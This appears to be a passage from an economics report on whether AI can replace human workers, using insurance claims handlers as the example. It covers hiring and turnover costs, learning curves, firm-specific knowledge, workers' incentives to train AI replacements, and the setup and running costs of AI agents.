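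### What happens when someone leaves

Two studies avoid employers' estimates and look at what happens to a business when a worker goes.

Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover*, studied 118 menswear stores in China, each with a team of two to seven people. They had daily sales figures, and every worker who left gave two weeks' notice, so they could tell whether departures lowered sales or falling sales led workers to leave. One departure cost the company about 63 days of a worker's wages, in four roughly equal parts. Sales dipped when the worker gave notice, which Kuhn and Yu attribute to colleagues helping to recruit a successor. Sales dipped again just before the worker left, as morale fell, then while the team was short-staffed, and finally when the replacement joined.

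Only some of these losses matter to the choice between a person and AI. Morale would drop before a departure whether a person or AI took over the job, so roughly a quarter of the cost would remain even if AI filled every vacancy.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers*, estimated much larger costs by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the year after a death and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that firms paid extra to keep them. A firm that could easily replace the dead worker would have had no reason to do this. The earnings increases were concentrated among people in the same occupation as the worker who had died. Jäger and colleagues used an economic model to calculate how expensive replacement must be to explain these increases, and estimated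 between 65 and 278 percent of the dead worker's annual salary.

Jäger and colleagues contrast their estimate with survey estimates of about one month's pay, but the German surveys that count coworkers' time give about four months, roughly half the low end of their estimate. The remaining gap has several possible causes. Their figure includes the loss of an experienced worker's knowledge and the cost of keeping the other workers, neither of which is part of the three-part formula, and it depends on the model. It is also based on deaths, which come without warning, whereas workers who resign usually give notice. Kuhn and Yu argue that studies of sudden exits probably overstate the cost of everyday turnover. In the stores they studied, only a quarter of departures left a team short of staff at all.

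Jäger and colleagues' figure is probably too high for an insurer deciding whether to use AI for a vacant job, because the departed handler's knowledge is gone whether the insurer chooses AI or a new hire.

### Figures from the human-resources industry

Managers are more likely to have seen figures from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals. SHRM's *2026 Recruiting Executives Benchmarking* gives a median cost per hire of $1,300 for jobs below executive level and $15,000 for executives. These figures cover only recruiting costs (agency and advertising fees, travel, relocation, recruiters' pay and software), not training, the new hire's lower productivity at first or coworkers' time. The sample is also weak for this purpose, because SHRM surveyed its own members, did not weight the 4,657 responses to match the mix of American employers, and allowed people to skip questions.

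The choice between a median and an average matters here too. SHRM (2025) reported an average of $5,475 for nonexecutive jobs, in a year when the median was $1,200, so writers can make hiring look expensive or cheap by choosing which figure to quote. Both are useful as rough measures of search cost, but neither measures the full cost of hiring and training a worker.

Some published estimates are high. Equitable Growth's *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs* (2020) averaged 31 case studies and estimated the cost of turnover at 39.6 percent of annual pay. Equitable Growth argues that better working conditions would save employers money, and the case studies are not a random sample of American jobs. Still, the result is not far from the German surveys. Some companies have claimed much higher costs. Dube and colleagues mention a 1981 estimate by the drug company Merck of 1.5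 to 2.5 times annual salary.

Applied to a claims handler on the median American salary of $78,000, the estimates give very different costs.

| Source | What it counts | Share of annual pay | Cost for this handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM, 2026 median | Recruiting | Fixed sum | $1,300 |
| Dube and colleagues, average | Employers' overall estimate | 9% | $7,000 |
| Muehlemann and Pfeifer, Germany 2007 | Search and adaptation | 17% | $13,000 |
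| Kuhn and Yu | All losses from a departure | 17% | $13,500 |
| Aepli and colleagues, Switzerland 2016 | Search, adaptation and disruption | 25% | $19,500 |
| Aepli and colleagues, Germany 2017/18 | Search, adaptation and disruption | 36% | $28,000 |
| Equitable Growth | Turnover, as each case study defined it | 40% | $31,000 |
| Jäger and colleagues | Replacement, inferred from coworkers' pay | 65–278% | $51,000–$217,000 |

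The range from $19,500 to $28,000 is the best guide for comparing a new hire with AI, because it counts coworkers' time and excludes losses that would occur anyway. An insurer that spends $20,000 on each new handler is at the low end. But the ratios come from European workers with vocational qualifications, and nobody has measured them for American claims handlers.

### A large cost per hire, a small share of the wage bill

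Hiring accounts for only a small part of what employers spend on labor, although these sums look large next to a month's pay. Muehlemann and Pfeifer put it at 1.5 percent of the wage bill in California, 1.9 percent in Germany, 3.3 percent in Switzerland and 4.5 percent in the United Kingdom. The share is small because a firm pays wages every month but pays to fill a job only when someone leaves or the firm grows. Manning multiplies the cost of a hire by the share of workers who leave each year and divides by annual pay, which spreads the cost over a worker's stay.

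A firm with 100 employees who each earn €30,000 has a wage bill of €3 million. If each hire costs two months' pay, or €5,000, replacing 11 workers in a year costs €55,000, or 1.8 percent of the wage bill, and replacing 30 costs €150,000, or 5 percent. Hiring costs are a low share of the wage bill in Germany mostly because turnover is low, even though each hire is expensive. In California each hire is cheaper, but people change jobs more often.

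The four percentages are not strictly comparable. The German one comes from the 2007 survey, which omitted coworkers' time. With the 2017/18 cost per hire and the same turnover, it would be about 4 percent. The Californian one may be too low because its source probably undercounts hires. Dube and colleagues, whose own paper gives 1.2 percent, estimated hires from the number of workers with less than five years in their jobs, which misses anyone hired during that period who had already left. Their method implies that the average workplace replaces about a tenth of its staff each year, whereas Kuhn and Yu cite an official separation rate of 43 percent for the United States in 2017.

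Even if hiring costs equal 5 percent of pay, AI that eliminated them without changing wages would save an employer only five cents per dollar of pay. For most jobs, then, savings on hiring can change the employer's decision only if AI's price is close to the worker's full labor cost.

Swiss and German employers already face a similar choice, because they can train an apprentice instead of hiring a skilled worker. Aepli and colleagues estimated that when hiring costs rose by 10 percent, Swiss firms took on about 14 percent more apprentices. In Germany the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Swiss firms gain a net €3,000 on average from an apprentice, whereas German firms spend a net €6,500 a year on each one, more than they could recover by avoiding a hire. The Swiss estimate may be somewhat too high, because it comes from comparing firms that struggled to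 find skilled workers with firms that did not, and a firm that cannot find anyone may train apprentices regardless of hiring costs. Still, the difference between the two countries is consistent with hiring costs mattering more where training apprentices already pays for itself.

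## How long a new hire takes to become fully productive

A new hire's low output in the early months is one of the largest parts of the cost of filling a job. *Time to productivity* is how long a new hire takes to produce as much as an experienced worker in the same job, and the *learning curve* is how their output rises over that time. The cost depends on the whole curve, so someone who learns most of the job in two weeks and the last details in the fourth month costs an employer much less than someone who improves steadily over the same four months.

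Under the German surveys' method, a firm loses one month's output in total when a new hire starts at 60 percent of normal output and catches up after four months. This method treats output as constant within each month. If output rose in a straight line instead, the loss would be half the starting gap multiplied by the time, or ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 of a month's output. That is a fifth less for the same starting point and time to full productivity.

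### What American employers report

In *On-the-Job Training* (1997), Barron, Berger and Black used telephone surveys from 1982 and 1992 in which American employers described the last person they had hired. New hires received an average of 142 hours of training in their first three months in the 1982 survey and 150 in the 1992 survey. Of the 150 hours, 17 were formal courses, 41 were spent watching other people work, and 92 were informal help from managers and coworkers.

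Employers also rated output on a scale from 0 to 100. In both surveys the average rating for the first two weeks was 51, and the middle half of new hires scored between 30 and 75. Employers then estimated how many weeks someone with the right schooling but no experience in the job would need to become "fully trained and qualified". The median estimate was about six or seven weeks, but the average was 20 weeks in 1982 and 22 in 1992. A tenth of the jobs in 1992 needed a year or more, and one in twenty needed two years. The median and the average are both fair summaries, but neither is a good guide to a particular job. College graduates went into jobs that took an average of 37 weeks to learn, compared with 19 for high school graduates.

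Pay rose much less than output. Starting wages averaged about 87 percent of what a typical worker in the job earned two years later, although new hires began at about half of full output. Becker's theory could explain this if most of the skills were useful only at that firm, but nearly 60 percent of employers in the 1982 survey said that almost all the skills learned in the job were useful elsewhere. Barron and colleagues treat this as a puzzle. Employers appear to pay for most of the learning, including learning that a rival could use, so an employer that gave the job to AI would avoid most of that cost.

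*The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages* (Bishop, 1994) used the 1982 survey to compare pairs of people whom 659 firms had hired for the same job. Their average productivity ratings were 49 in the first two weeks, 65 over the rest of the first three months, and 75 at the time of the interview, when they had been in the job for less than two years. People learned fastest at the start, but the ratings don't show when they finished learning, because 100 meant the best output that any employee in the position could achieve, and an ordinary veteran would also score below that.

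Managers also overestimate how quickly new hires learn. Bishop (1993), in *Improving Job Matches in the U.S. Labor Market*, found that managers in a 1987 survey of small and medium-sized firms expected new hires to rate 73 after six months but rated them at 64.6. About a quarter of the new hires fell short of expectations by 20 points or more. An insurer that compares AI with its own forecast of a new handler's progress will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of using a person.

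### Output that someone counted

All of these figures are managers' opinions. *Productivity Changes without Formal Training* (Weiss, 1994) instead used records of physical output for about 2,000 newly hired production workers at three plants of a large telecommunications manufacturer. Between the first and second months, the median worker's output rose by 11 to 45 percent, depending on the plant and the year of hire. Between the fifth and sixth months, it rose by 1 percent or less.

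The plant that made large computers had the most complex jobs. Its median monthly gains in output were about 35, 8, 3, 2 and 0.3 percent. Compounding them gives a rough learning curve on which a worker starts at 65 percent of sixth-month output, reaches 88 percent in the second month, and loses a little over half a month's output in total. If the worker had improved in equal monthly steps, as the German method assumes, the loss would have been about one month's output. The German surveys may therefore overstate lost output in jobs that people learn quickly at first.

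Weiss's records have weaknesses too. Closely monitored workers may press one another not to work too fast, so the plateau at six months could be the pace the group tolerated. Assembling telephone equipment is also probably quicker to learn than settling contested insurance claims, and its output is much easier to count.

### What the newcomer already knows

Few new hires are complete beginners. They had an average of 2.3 years of relevant experience in the 1982 survey and 5.3 years in the 1987 survey. The best evidence on how much such experience helps comes from *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed managers and owners at 2,747 Danish firms starting in November 2020. Respondents estimated how many years a worker in their firm's most common occupation would need at the firm before more time there brought no meaningful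 gain in productivity. They answered first for a worker with no relevant experience, then for workers with increasing amounts of it.

| Relevant experience before joining | All jobs | Jobs a beginner learns in 1 year | Jobs a beginner learns in 3–4 years | Jobs that take a beginner 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 1–2 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
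| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 5–9 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Even someone with ten years' experience needs about eight months to become fully productive at a new firm. By this measure, experience elsewhere can replace about two-thirds of a beginner's learning time, and the remaining third has to be spent at the firm. In jobs that take a beginner at least five years to learn, the first few years of outside experience replace time at the firm almost one for one. In quickly learned jobs they replace much less, presumably because more of the learning is specific to the firm.

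Bishop's American pairs show a similar pattern. Compared with five years of irrelevant experience, five years of relevant experience raised output by 25 percent in the first two weeks and by 8 or 9 percent at the time of the interview, and it cut training time by about a third. Five years of irrelevant experience was associated with slightly lower output during the first three months. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) finds from wage data that a substantial part of what workers gain from experience appears to be portable between firms.

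The Danish times are far longer than the American ones, partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Danish survey asked when a worker would stop improving, which happens later than becoming "fully trained and qualified", the American wording. The shortest answer it allowed for a beginner was one year, which nearly half the firms chose, though some of those jobs may take only six weeks to learn.

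The Danish and American results also differ on how productive newcomers are when they start. American managers rated the average newcomer at 51 percent of full productivity. Caplin and colleagues instead inferred output in Denmark from wages and learning times, using a model in which pay and output balance over the whole period of employment. For jobs that a beginner learns in a year, they estimate that output grows 12 percent annually, which implies that newcomers start at nearly 90 percent. This starting level is probably too high, because they assumed the smallest gap between starting pay and starting output that would fit the observed wages.

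The total loss varies less than these differences suggest, at least in ordinary jobs. The Danish curve for a one-year job gives a loss of about 0.7 of a month's output. If productivity instead rises in a straight line from 51 percent, the loss is about a third of a month's output with the American median time and one and a quarter months' with the American average. The loss is much larger in the jobs that take longest to learn. On the Danish estimates, a beginner in a job that takes about six years to learn produces over a year's output less than an experienced worker would, although lower pay in the early years offsets part of that.

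In the same model, for the jobs that take longest to learn, replacing an employee who has five years at the firm with a recruit who has five years' experience elsewhere initially lowers output by about 15 percent. An estimate based on wages alone would put the loss at only 5.5 percent.

### Official training times by occupation

None of these surveys gives a figure for claims handlers. Official American data do cover individual occupations, but only in broad bands.

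The Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns each occupation a typical kind of on-the-job training. Short-term training lasts up to a month, moderate-term training more than a month and up to a year, and long-term training more than a year. Apprenticeships and internships have their own categories, and some occupations need no training after hiring. The Bureau has classed claims adjusters as needing long-term training. The categories describe how long a worker takes to become competent, which may happen well before the worker matches an experienced colleague. Each occupation also has only one category, so the categories don't capture how much the time varies between insurers.

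O*NET sorts occupations into five *job zones* by the education, experience and training they require. Each zone corresponds to a range of *specific vocational preparation*, a nine-level scale that runs from a short demonstration to more than ten years. The scale counts vocational schooling and time in earlier jobs as well as training by the current employer, so a job can have a high rating even if a well-prepared recruit needs little further training. O*NET also asks workers about on-site and on-the-job training. Their answers are closer to what an employer needs to know, but they are also given as ranges of time.

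The age of the ratings is another problem. The vocational preparation scale comes from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department last revised in 1991. Many entries in that edition dated from the 1970s. O*NET updates occupations in rotation, so the ratings for two occupations may be years apart. The American surveys of new hires are also old. Weiss's workers started in 1977 and 1979, and even the 1992 survey came before most offices used the web.

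### How much to trust the estimates

An employer's estimate for a single job is weak evidence. In 1993 Barron and colleagues separately asked new hires and their employers how long a beginner would take to become fully trained. Both sides answered for 222 hires. The averages were close, at 19 weeks from employers and 21 from workers, but the correlation between the paired answers was only 0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For starting wages it was 0.97. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the workers had been in the job for only about four weeks. Caplin and colleagues checked the Danish managers' answers about occupations and wages against government records and found that they matched well, but no such records exist for learning times.

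"Fully productive" is also hard to define in a job like claims handling. An insurer can count closed files, but a newcomer could match a veteran's count if managers give beginners the easier ones. The count also doesn't include errors that surface later. Scholars who study how organizations absorb newcomers face a similar difficulty. One study, *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, put that question to board members of professional associations in 35 occupations.

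Figures in business publications are usually harder to check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* reports a study by the bank Mellon Financial in which clerical recruits took eight weeks to reach full productivity and recruits to some other jobs took 20. The web page *Measure Onboarding Effectiveness with Employee Time-to-Productivity*, by the vendor CGS, describes a "productivity tax" of 20 weeks or more and attributes the calculation to a leadership coach. Twenty weeks is close to the American average from 1982, but the median in that survey was under seven weeks. CGS also sells help with training, so it has a reason to prefer the larger number.

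### What to record for an AI agent

To get a comparable figure for an AI agent, a firm would need to measure the agent's weekly output against an experienced worker's on the same mix of cases. It would have to start counting when it began paying for the project, so as to include the time needed to connect the agent to the firm's systems. It should also count the hours staff spent helping the agent and correcting its mistakes, as the American surveys counted 92 hours of help for a new hire.

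A firm comparing an agent with a recruit needs to know how far each falls short of a veteran's output over a stated period. A single date for "full productivity" is not enough, because an agent may stop improving before it matches a veteran. If an agent produces 80 percent of a veteran's output from the first day and never improves, it falls short by 2.4 months' output over a year, whereas the recruit in the German example falls short by one month. Over two years the agent's shortfall is 4.8 months and the recruit's is still one. Whether the agent is worth having depends on its price, but the firm can't work that out from a claim that the agent was "productive on day one".

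The record would also have to distinguish what the agent knew on arrival from what it learned at the firm. Testing it on another insurer's claims, without this firm's instructions, would give a rough equivalent of a recruit's outside experience. The firm should also log every change of model and every loss of stored notes, because either could lower the agent's output again, whereas a human handler normally learns a firm's rules only once. Thirty human handlers would each have to learn those rules, but thirty copies of an agent could share one set of notes, so the firm should report the learning cost per copy as well as in total.

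## Knowledge that exists only inside the firm

Danish managers estimated that a recruit with ten years of relevant experience needs about eight months to become fully productive at a new firm. An AI system trained on every insurance textbook starts at an insurer in much the same position, because it lacks what people learn only by working at that firm. The cost of supplying the missing knowledge depends on what kind it is, and discussions of AI at work often fail to distinguish between three kinds.

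*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. The columnist Sarah O'Connor quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it, "We can know more than we can tell", in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Firm-specific knowledge* is worth more in one firm than elsewhere, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Unshared records* are a firm's documents that outsiders, including AI developers, have never seen.

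An insurance claims handler's job contains all of these, in various combinations.

| What the handler knows | Useful at other insurers? | Written down? | What an AI system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to tell an old water stain from a fresh one | Yes | No, and hard to put into words | Many examples with the right answer attached |
| How the insurer's policy defines a flood | Hardly | Yes, in a manual | The manual |
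| Which local builders pad their estimates | Yes, in the same town | Yes, scattered across old claim files | Permission to read the files |
| Which manager approves unusual settlements, and on what grounds | No | No, though any colleague could explain | Someone to ask |

Knowledge can be specific to a firm without being a serious obstacle to AI. The manager's habits are the most firm-specific item in the table, but an AI could learn them in a ten-minute conversation. Interpreting the water stain is the hardest item to teach, but a developer could teach it once and sell the result to every insurer.

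In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 employed Americans, and over 80 percent reported having some or a lot of expertise beyond their firm's documents and training materials, in areas such as dealing with clients. The survey doesn't separate knowledge the workers couldn't put into words from knowledge nobody had asked them to write down.

### Lazear's mix of ordinary skills

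The economist Edward Lazear argued in 2009 that firm-specific skills, as Gary Becker described them, may hardly exist. Every skill is useful at some other firm, and firms differ only in how much weight they give to each. With two skills, A and B, a worker's output is

output = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

where λ is the weight a particular firm puts on skill A.

Suppose A is knowledge of building costs, B is negotiation, and our insurer sets λ at 0.8 because it mostly handles flooded houses. A handler who scores 10 on building costs and 4 on negotiation produces 8.8 at our insurer, but 7 at an insurer that weights the skills equally. A recruit who scores 7 on both produces 7 at either firm, so our insurer loses about a fifth of the job's output when it replaces the handler with this recruit, even though both skills are useful elsewhere.

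Lazear's account implies that a worker loses less by changing employers when many employers are nearby, since one of them probably wants a similar mix of skills. Likewise, a firm loses less when replacing a worker if many workers are nearby. In a *thin market*, where few local workers have the relevant skills, both the worker and the firm do worse.

On this account, firm-specific skill is no special barrier to AI. People specialize because learning takes time, whereas a model could be good at everything the job requires. A model that scored 9 on both skills would produce 9 at any insurer. But AI's abilities are uneven, and a model that scored 10 and 2 would produce 8.4 at our insurer and 6 at the other, so the same system could be worth buying at one firm but not at its competitor. Lazear's theory fits the water stain much better than the manager's habits, which are facts about one office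 rather than a skill. The Danish estimate of eight months could reflect either an unfamiliar mix of skills or many such facts to learn.

### What sudden deaths reveal about replacing a worker

The study of sudden deaths in small German firms is useful here because it covers whatever made a worker hard to replace. Jäger and colleagues studied deaths rather than resignations because people may resign when a firm is failing. They used social security records to find people who died between 1980 and 2007 while working full-time at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They kept only workers under 65 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years, which excluded most deaths that an employer could have expected.

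They paired each worker who died with a similar worker at a firm where nobody had died. The pairs matched on age, sex, education, earnings and firm size, all measured four years before the death. Coworkers' pay moved in parallel in the two groups of firms until the death, so any later gap was probably an effect of the death.

After a worker died, employment at the firm fell for a while and hiring rose sharply. Jäger and colleagues found that the remaining workers together earned about €4,241 more over five years than they otherwise would have. These workers were also more willing to stay, which rules out the explanation that they wanted more money because the workplace had become less pleasant. They may have worked longer hours, but after allowing for this, the economists estimated that replacing a worker costs 65 percent of annual pay, the bottom of their range.

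The pay gains went to coworkers in the dead worker's occupation, who could take over the work. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, pay fell for coworkers in other occupations, presumably because they had depended on that person's work.

Coworkers' pay responded more strongly when the person who died had been at the firm for a long time or worked in a specialized occupation. The response was also stronger in thin markets, where relatively few people in the area did the same work, and specialized occupations accounted for this difference. A firm that can't find a specialist nearby has more reason to pay the specialists it still has to stay.

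These results have opposite implications for AI. A software company can supply a small town as easily as a city, so AI could be most valuable where local specialists are scarce. But long service probably matters because of what the person had learned at the firm, which AI could not recover. The study doesn't show how much of the cost comes from each source. In the firms it covers, one person may be the only one who knows something, which is less likely at an insurer with thirty claims handlers.

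### The argument that AI must learn on the job

Some people think that AI can't replace workers at all until it learns as they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of an employee's value comes from what they pick up on the job, such as context, lessons from their own mistakes and many small improvements.
2. People pick these things up by practicing and adjusting, and written instructions can't replace the practice.
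3. An AI model's abilities stay as they were when the developer released it, and it loses whatever it works out during a session when the session ends.
4. The available workarounds don't fix this.
5. So AI can do many of an employee's tasks, but it can't do the employee's job until models learn on the job.

Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker after reading them. No set of notes would be good enough. He also cites his own business, where he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, rated them 5 out of 10, and still hired people. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it had lost that understanding by the next session.

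Patel considered written summaries and further training as workarounds. The coding agent Claude Code compressed long sessions into summaries, and it would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Developers can also train a model by rewarding good results, but Patel's human editors improved without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work.

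Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would have gone, which still allows for a very large loss of jobs. He also gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years, with partial versions arriving sooner. In the same essay, copied as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that the money AI companies spend on teaching models to use particular software is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

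Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reports that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also judged agents by whether an employer would prefer them to an employee or intern, and thought they would take about a decade to meet that standard.

The weakest step in Patel's argument is the one from learning to replacement. An employer compares costs, so a system that never improves can still be the better buy if it starts out good and cheap enough. The claim about where an employee's value comes from also holds much better for some jobs than others. The typical American job in the surveys of the 1980s and 1990s took a beginner six or seven weeks to learn, so a veteran can't have accumulated much knowledge. Claims handling takes longer to learn, so the argument is stronger there.

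### Replies to the argument

**Context and memory.** A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at once. A firm can fill it with manuals, past cases and notes from earlier sessions, which is enough for everything in the handler's table except the water stain. Patel's experience with the essay suggests that a model can pick up someone's taste from corrections while they remain in its context window. The failure with Claude Code came from a bad summary. A firm could reduce such failures by requiring its agents to record reasons as well as decisions, but that would not help with skills that nobody can describe.

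Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that training by reward could resemble the way people learn, which is by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt, but both are differences of degree and both are shrinking. Greenblatt thought that some fine-tuning (further training on examples of the work) would already have solved the podcast tasks, but that nobody had packaged it as an easy feature. He also thought that most useful tasks in mid-2025 had other bottlenecks. For example, agents could not match a software engineer given three hours. Agents have since passed that limit, which makes learning more likely to be the remaining obstacle.

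Firms could give AI far more records of their work than they do. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 75 percent of American firms collected data on their workers through monitoring tools. Such data can capture tacit knowledge, because a recording shows what an experienced worker does even if the worker can't explain it. But Ioannis Antonoglou, chief technology officer of the AI developer Reflection AI, warns that companies keep transactions and finished documents, while people often make decisions on calls that nobody records (Neely 2026, *Data captures the output, not the work*, Semafor). He expects companies to take one or two decades to rethink how they work. An insurer that already records its phone calls is better placed than most companies to capture these decisions, except those made in person.

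Patel stressed that copies of a model could pool what they learn, which people can't do. American employers in the 1992 survey gave each new hire about 150 hours of training in the first three months, or 4,500 hours for thirty hires. If teaching an agent took ten times as long but thirty copies shared the result, the total would be 1,500 hours. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that once he works out how to get AI to do something, it's done. Sharing saves the most training time inside one firm, since an insurer has little reason to let a competitor's agents learn from its files.

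Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, went further than any of these replies when he said in October 2026 that he would "somewhat regretfully" choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, stood by this view while admitting that it might be wrong and that many former colleagues disliked it. Even if he is right, the council is a favorable case for AI, because many of its economists stay only a year or two and have little time to build up knowledge that a newcomer would lack.

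### How well AI picks up a firm's practices

Direct evidence from 2026 is scarce, and the clearest example is second-hand. O'Connor describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, whose staff search news stories and financial documents for anything that might affect their investments. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85 percent of the time.

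The result supports Patel on instructions and Greenblatt on fine-tuning, but it covers only one task at one firm. O'Connor doesn't report how often Bridgewater's experts agree with one another, so 85 percent could be close to human performance or well short of it. A firm would still have to pay someone to catch the errors. The experiment also depended on the experts' help. O'Connor says Ford relied on experts too, rehiring veteran engineers to improve automated quality systems that were performing badly.

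The evidence from customer support is much better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025). The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use or ignore them. Access to it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Newer and weaker agents gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

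This is probably because the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. Cullen and colleagues explain that developers of such systems often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, or mark which transcripts came from them, so that the model imitates those people. The transcripts therefore contained some of what the best agents knew, even if those agents couldn't have written a guide to it. Support chats are an easy case, however, because nearly all of the work is done in text, whereas a transcript of a claims handler's calls would leave out what the handler saw in the kitchen.

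The study also complicates comparisons between AI and a new hire, because the assistant made human agents productive sooner, which lowers the cost of hiring. If a claims assistant cut a recruit's learning time by two-thirds, an AI system meant to replace the recruit would have to beat a worker who was cheaper to train. Whether such tools have led firms to hire more or fewer young people is a separate question.

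### Paying a worker to train a replacement

Bridgewater's experts had to cooperate, and other workers may refuse. Cullen and colleagues showed some survey participants a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of people's work, while others saw a similar video that left this out. In a version with 971 participants, summarized by the research institute Harvard D3, 41 percent of those who had learned about the training turned down $10 for the use of their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of the others. Lee (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, found that knowledge workers worried about losing control and being replaced when deciding whether to let AI reuse their expertise, but thought more about being helpful when the expertise would go to human colleagues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, covers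 surveys on open resistance.

In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) worked out what this reluctance would cost an employer. Their example is Meta, which in April 2026 began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI while it was cutting about 10 percent of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and by June Meta had scaled it back.

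The model builds on a standard theory in which firms pay workers extra so that they have more to lose by slacking. The worker can shirk, cooperate or obstruct. A worker who shirks makes no effort and produces nothing. One who cooperates does the job in a way that the AI can learn from. One who obstructs does the job equally well but gives the AI nothing useful, for instance by dealing with customers on channels that nobody records. Once the AI has learned the job, the worker loses it.

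The worker's *rent* is how much better off the worker is with the job than without it. If training ends at random at a steady rate, the rent needed to prevent shirking is

without AI: rent = c / s

with AI in training: rent = c / (s − t)

where c is what a month of effort costs the worker, s is the monthly chance that the firm catches a shirker, and t is the monthly chance that a cooperating worker completes the AI's training. Suppose that effort costs a handler the equivalent of $500 a month, that the insurer catches a shirker after five months on average, and that training takes ten months on average. Then s is 0.2 and t is 0.1. Without AI, the rent has to be $2,500. With AI, hard work brings its own risk of losing the job, so shirking raises the monthly risk by only 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the rent has to double to $5,000. If the handler discounts the future by 1 percent a month, the insurer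 has to pay about $525 more each month, or some $5,250 over the ten months.

The handler is therefore better off for having been hired to train a replacement. The firm may also train the AI more slowly than it could. If an insurer needs fifteen months on average to notice obstruction, a handler whose cooperation would end the job in ten months gains by obstructing, so the insurer has to make the training last at least fifteen. Gans and Landry add that a slow-learning system can create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the worker is also building something the firm will own. A fast-learning system can destroy a job without automating it, because a firm that won't pay the higher wage hires nobody, and the AI then has nobody to learn from.

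A bonus on completion solves the problem more cheaply. In the example, paying the handler $2,500 when the AI is ready would let the insurer return the handler's wage to its old level and train the AI as fast as the technology allows. But the handler would have to trust the insurer to pay, and the insurer would gain by denying that this handler's help had completed the training.

Gans and Landry's result is theoretical and concerns one worker at a time. Cullen and colleagues model a firm with several workers that renegotiates pay after the AI has learned. In their model, AI lowers wages because the firm could manage without any particular person. If workers' knowledge overlaps completely, someone who owns the data from their own work can't get anything for it, because a colleague's data would do just as well. Workers can avoid this by selling their data as a group. O'Connor expects people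 with hard-won tacit knowledge to gain bargaining power, which seems most likely where few others share that knowledge.

An insurer with thirty similar claims handlers might need to pay only a few of them to train the AI. A firm with only one has to reach an agreement with that person before they resign. If it tries to fill the vacancy with AI afterwards, the AI will have only the files to learn from.

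## What it costs to put AI in a job

The *substitution cost* is everything a firm spends to get a job's output from AI. For an insurer, paying claims handlers to train an AI system is only part of that cost. Most of the parts have a rough counterpart in the cost of employing a person.

| Cost of a person | Cost of AI | When the firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Search and training | Setup: choosing a system, connecting it to records, writing instructions, testing | Before the first useful output |
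| Wages and benefits | Running cost: tokens, subscriptions, cloud computing | With every task |
| Supervision | Verification: staff time spent checking output | With every task, or every task in a sample |
| Mistakes | Errors: corrections, refunds, lawsuits | Sometimes a year or more later |
| Turnover | Repeat setup when the model or the work changes | Every so often |

*Unlocking agentic value*, a paper by the consulting firm EY, splits the cost of an AI agent into seven items. Most companies budget for tokens, subscriptions and cloud infrastructure, but leave out risk controls, reorganizing the work, recovering from failures, and taxes on AI agents, which don't exist yet. EY sells advice on such matters and so gains from making them look complicated, but all the omitted items except the taxes are real expenses.

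The cost of repeating setup is the easiest to forget. EY notes that the cost of reorganizing work often recurs with every major model upgrade, on a schedule that the AI developer sets. For example, according to *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list as of November 2026, OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, and existing customers' fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A firm that had fine-tuned a model on its own practices would then have to teach another model some other way.

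*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) distinguishes the liabilities a firm builds up through poor design and weak controls from the "stochastic tax", the continuing burden of running a system that doesn't behave the same way every time. Better design can lower these recurring costs but not remove them.

### Cost per acceptable output

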